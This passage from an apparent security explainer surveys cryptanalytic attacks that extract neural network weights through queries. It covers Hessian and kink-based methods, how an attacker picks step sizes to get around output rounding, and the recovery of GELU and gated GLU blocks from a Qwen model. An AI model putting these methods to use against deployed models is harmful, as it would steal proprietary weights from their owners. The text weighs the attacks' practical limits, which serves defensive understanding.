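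If the block rounds its outputs to four decimal places, for example, each answer can be off by up to 0.00005. This can cause an error of up to 2 in a diagonal entry of one output's Hessian at h = 0.01, but only about 0.002 at h = 0.3. The table shows the average absolute cosine for a GELU block with rounded outputs, and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001.

| Step h | Rounded outputs | Noisy outputs |
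|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A defender who tested only h = 0.01 would conclude that rounding stops the attack. But the attacker can choose a better step size without knowing the true weights, by checking how well the recovered directions explain the measured Hessians. Each new step size requires another 8,193 queries.

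Kink-based attacks must also choose a step length. Rounding can distort a slope measured over a short step, and a long step can cross a second kink. For outputs between 1 and 2, 16-bit rounding can make a slope measured over a step of 0.0001 wrong by 10. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as inapplicable to its targets, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding only the outputs is less of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues cite an attack that recovered models from rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

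### Access to the network

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation changes the leaked information from sudden changes in the gradient to curvature, but does not reliably reduce the leak. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack that recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other activations. The attack uses higher derivatives and the nearly linear stretches on either side of each activation's bend. For instance, GELU's slope is −0.01 at −3 and 1.01 at 3, so the gradient changes by nearly the same amount as at a ReLU kink, but over a longer distance. The paper reports that part of the recovery was easier for several activations than for ReLU.

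These attacks are limited more by the access they assume than by the choice of activation. Nearly all of them require a known architecture, arbitrary real-valued inputs and precise numerical outputs. An image service that accepts only 8-bit pixels and returns a label does not meet the last two requirements. Label-only attacks do not need numerical outputs, but they still need unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic, and they have fully extracted only tiny trained networks.

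Hasan and Vassilev assume an attacker with more unusual access, who can send vectors directly into one internal block, after the normalisation layer, and read the block's raw output. They suggest that an attacker could get this access when different machines run different parts of a model. A user who can only submit an image to the whole classifier does not have it.

Their derivation also does not cover the gated blocks in many current language models, where each hidden unit multiplies an activation φ(p·x) by a second weighted sum q·x. The Hessian of this product,

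φ″(p·x)(q·x) ppᵀ + φ′(p·x)(pqᵀ + qpᵀ),

mixes two weight vectors. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, separate them by comparing outputs at x and −x. In 64-bit arithmetic, they recovered blocks from six layers of a Qwen language model, covering all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, with median errors below 0.001%. Three of these layers took about 28 million queries each. In four tests at lower precision, on various models, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies reproduced every stored weight.

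The gated blocks come from real language models, but the attacker again queries them in isolation. Shi and Fu state that deriving a block's responses from a model's final API outputs is an unsolved problem.
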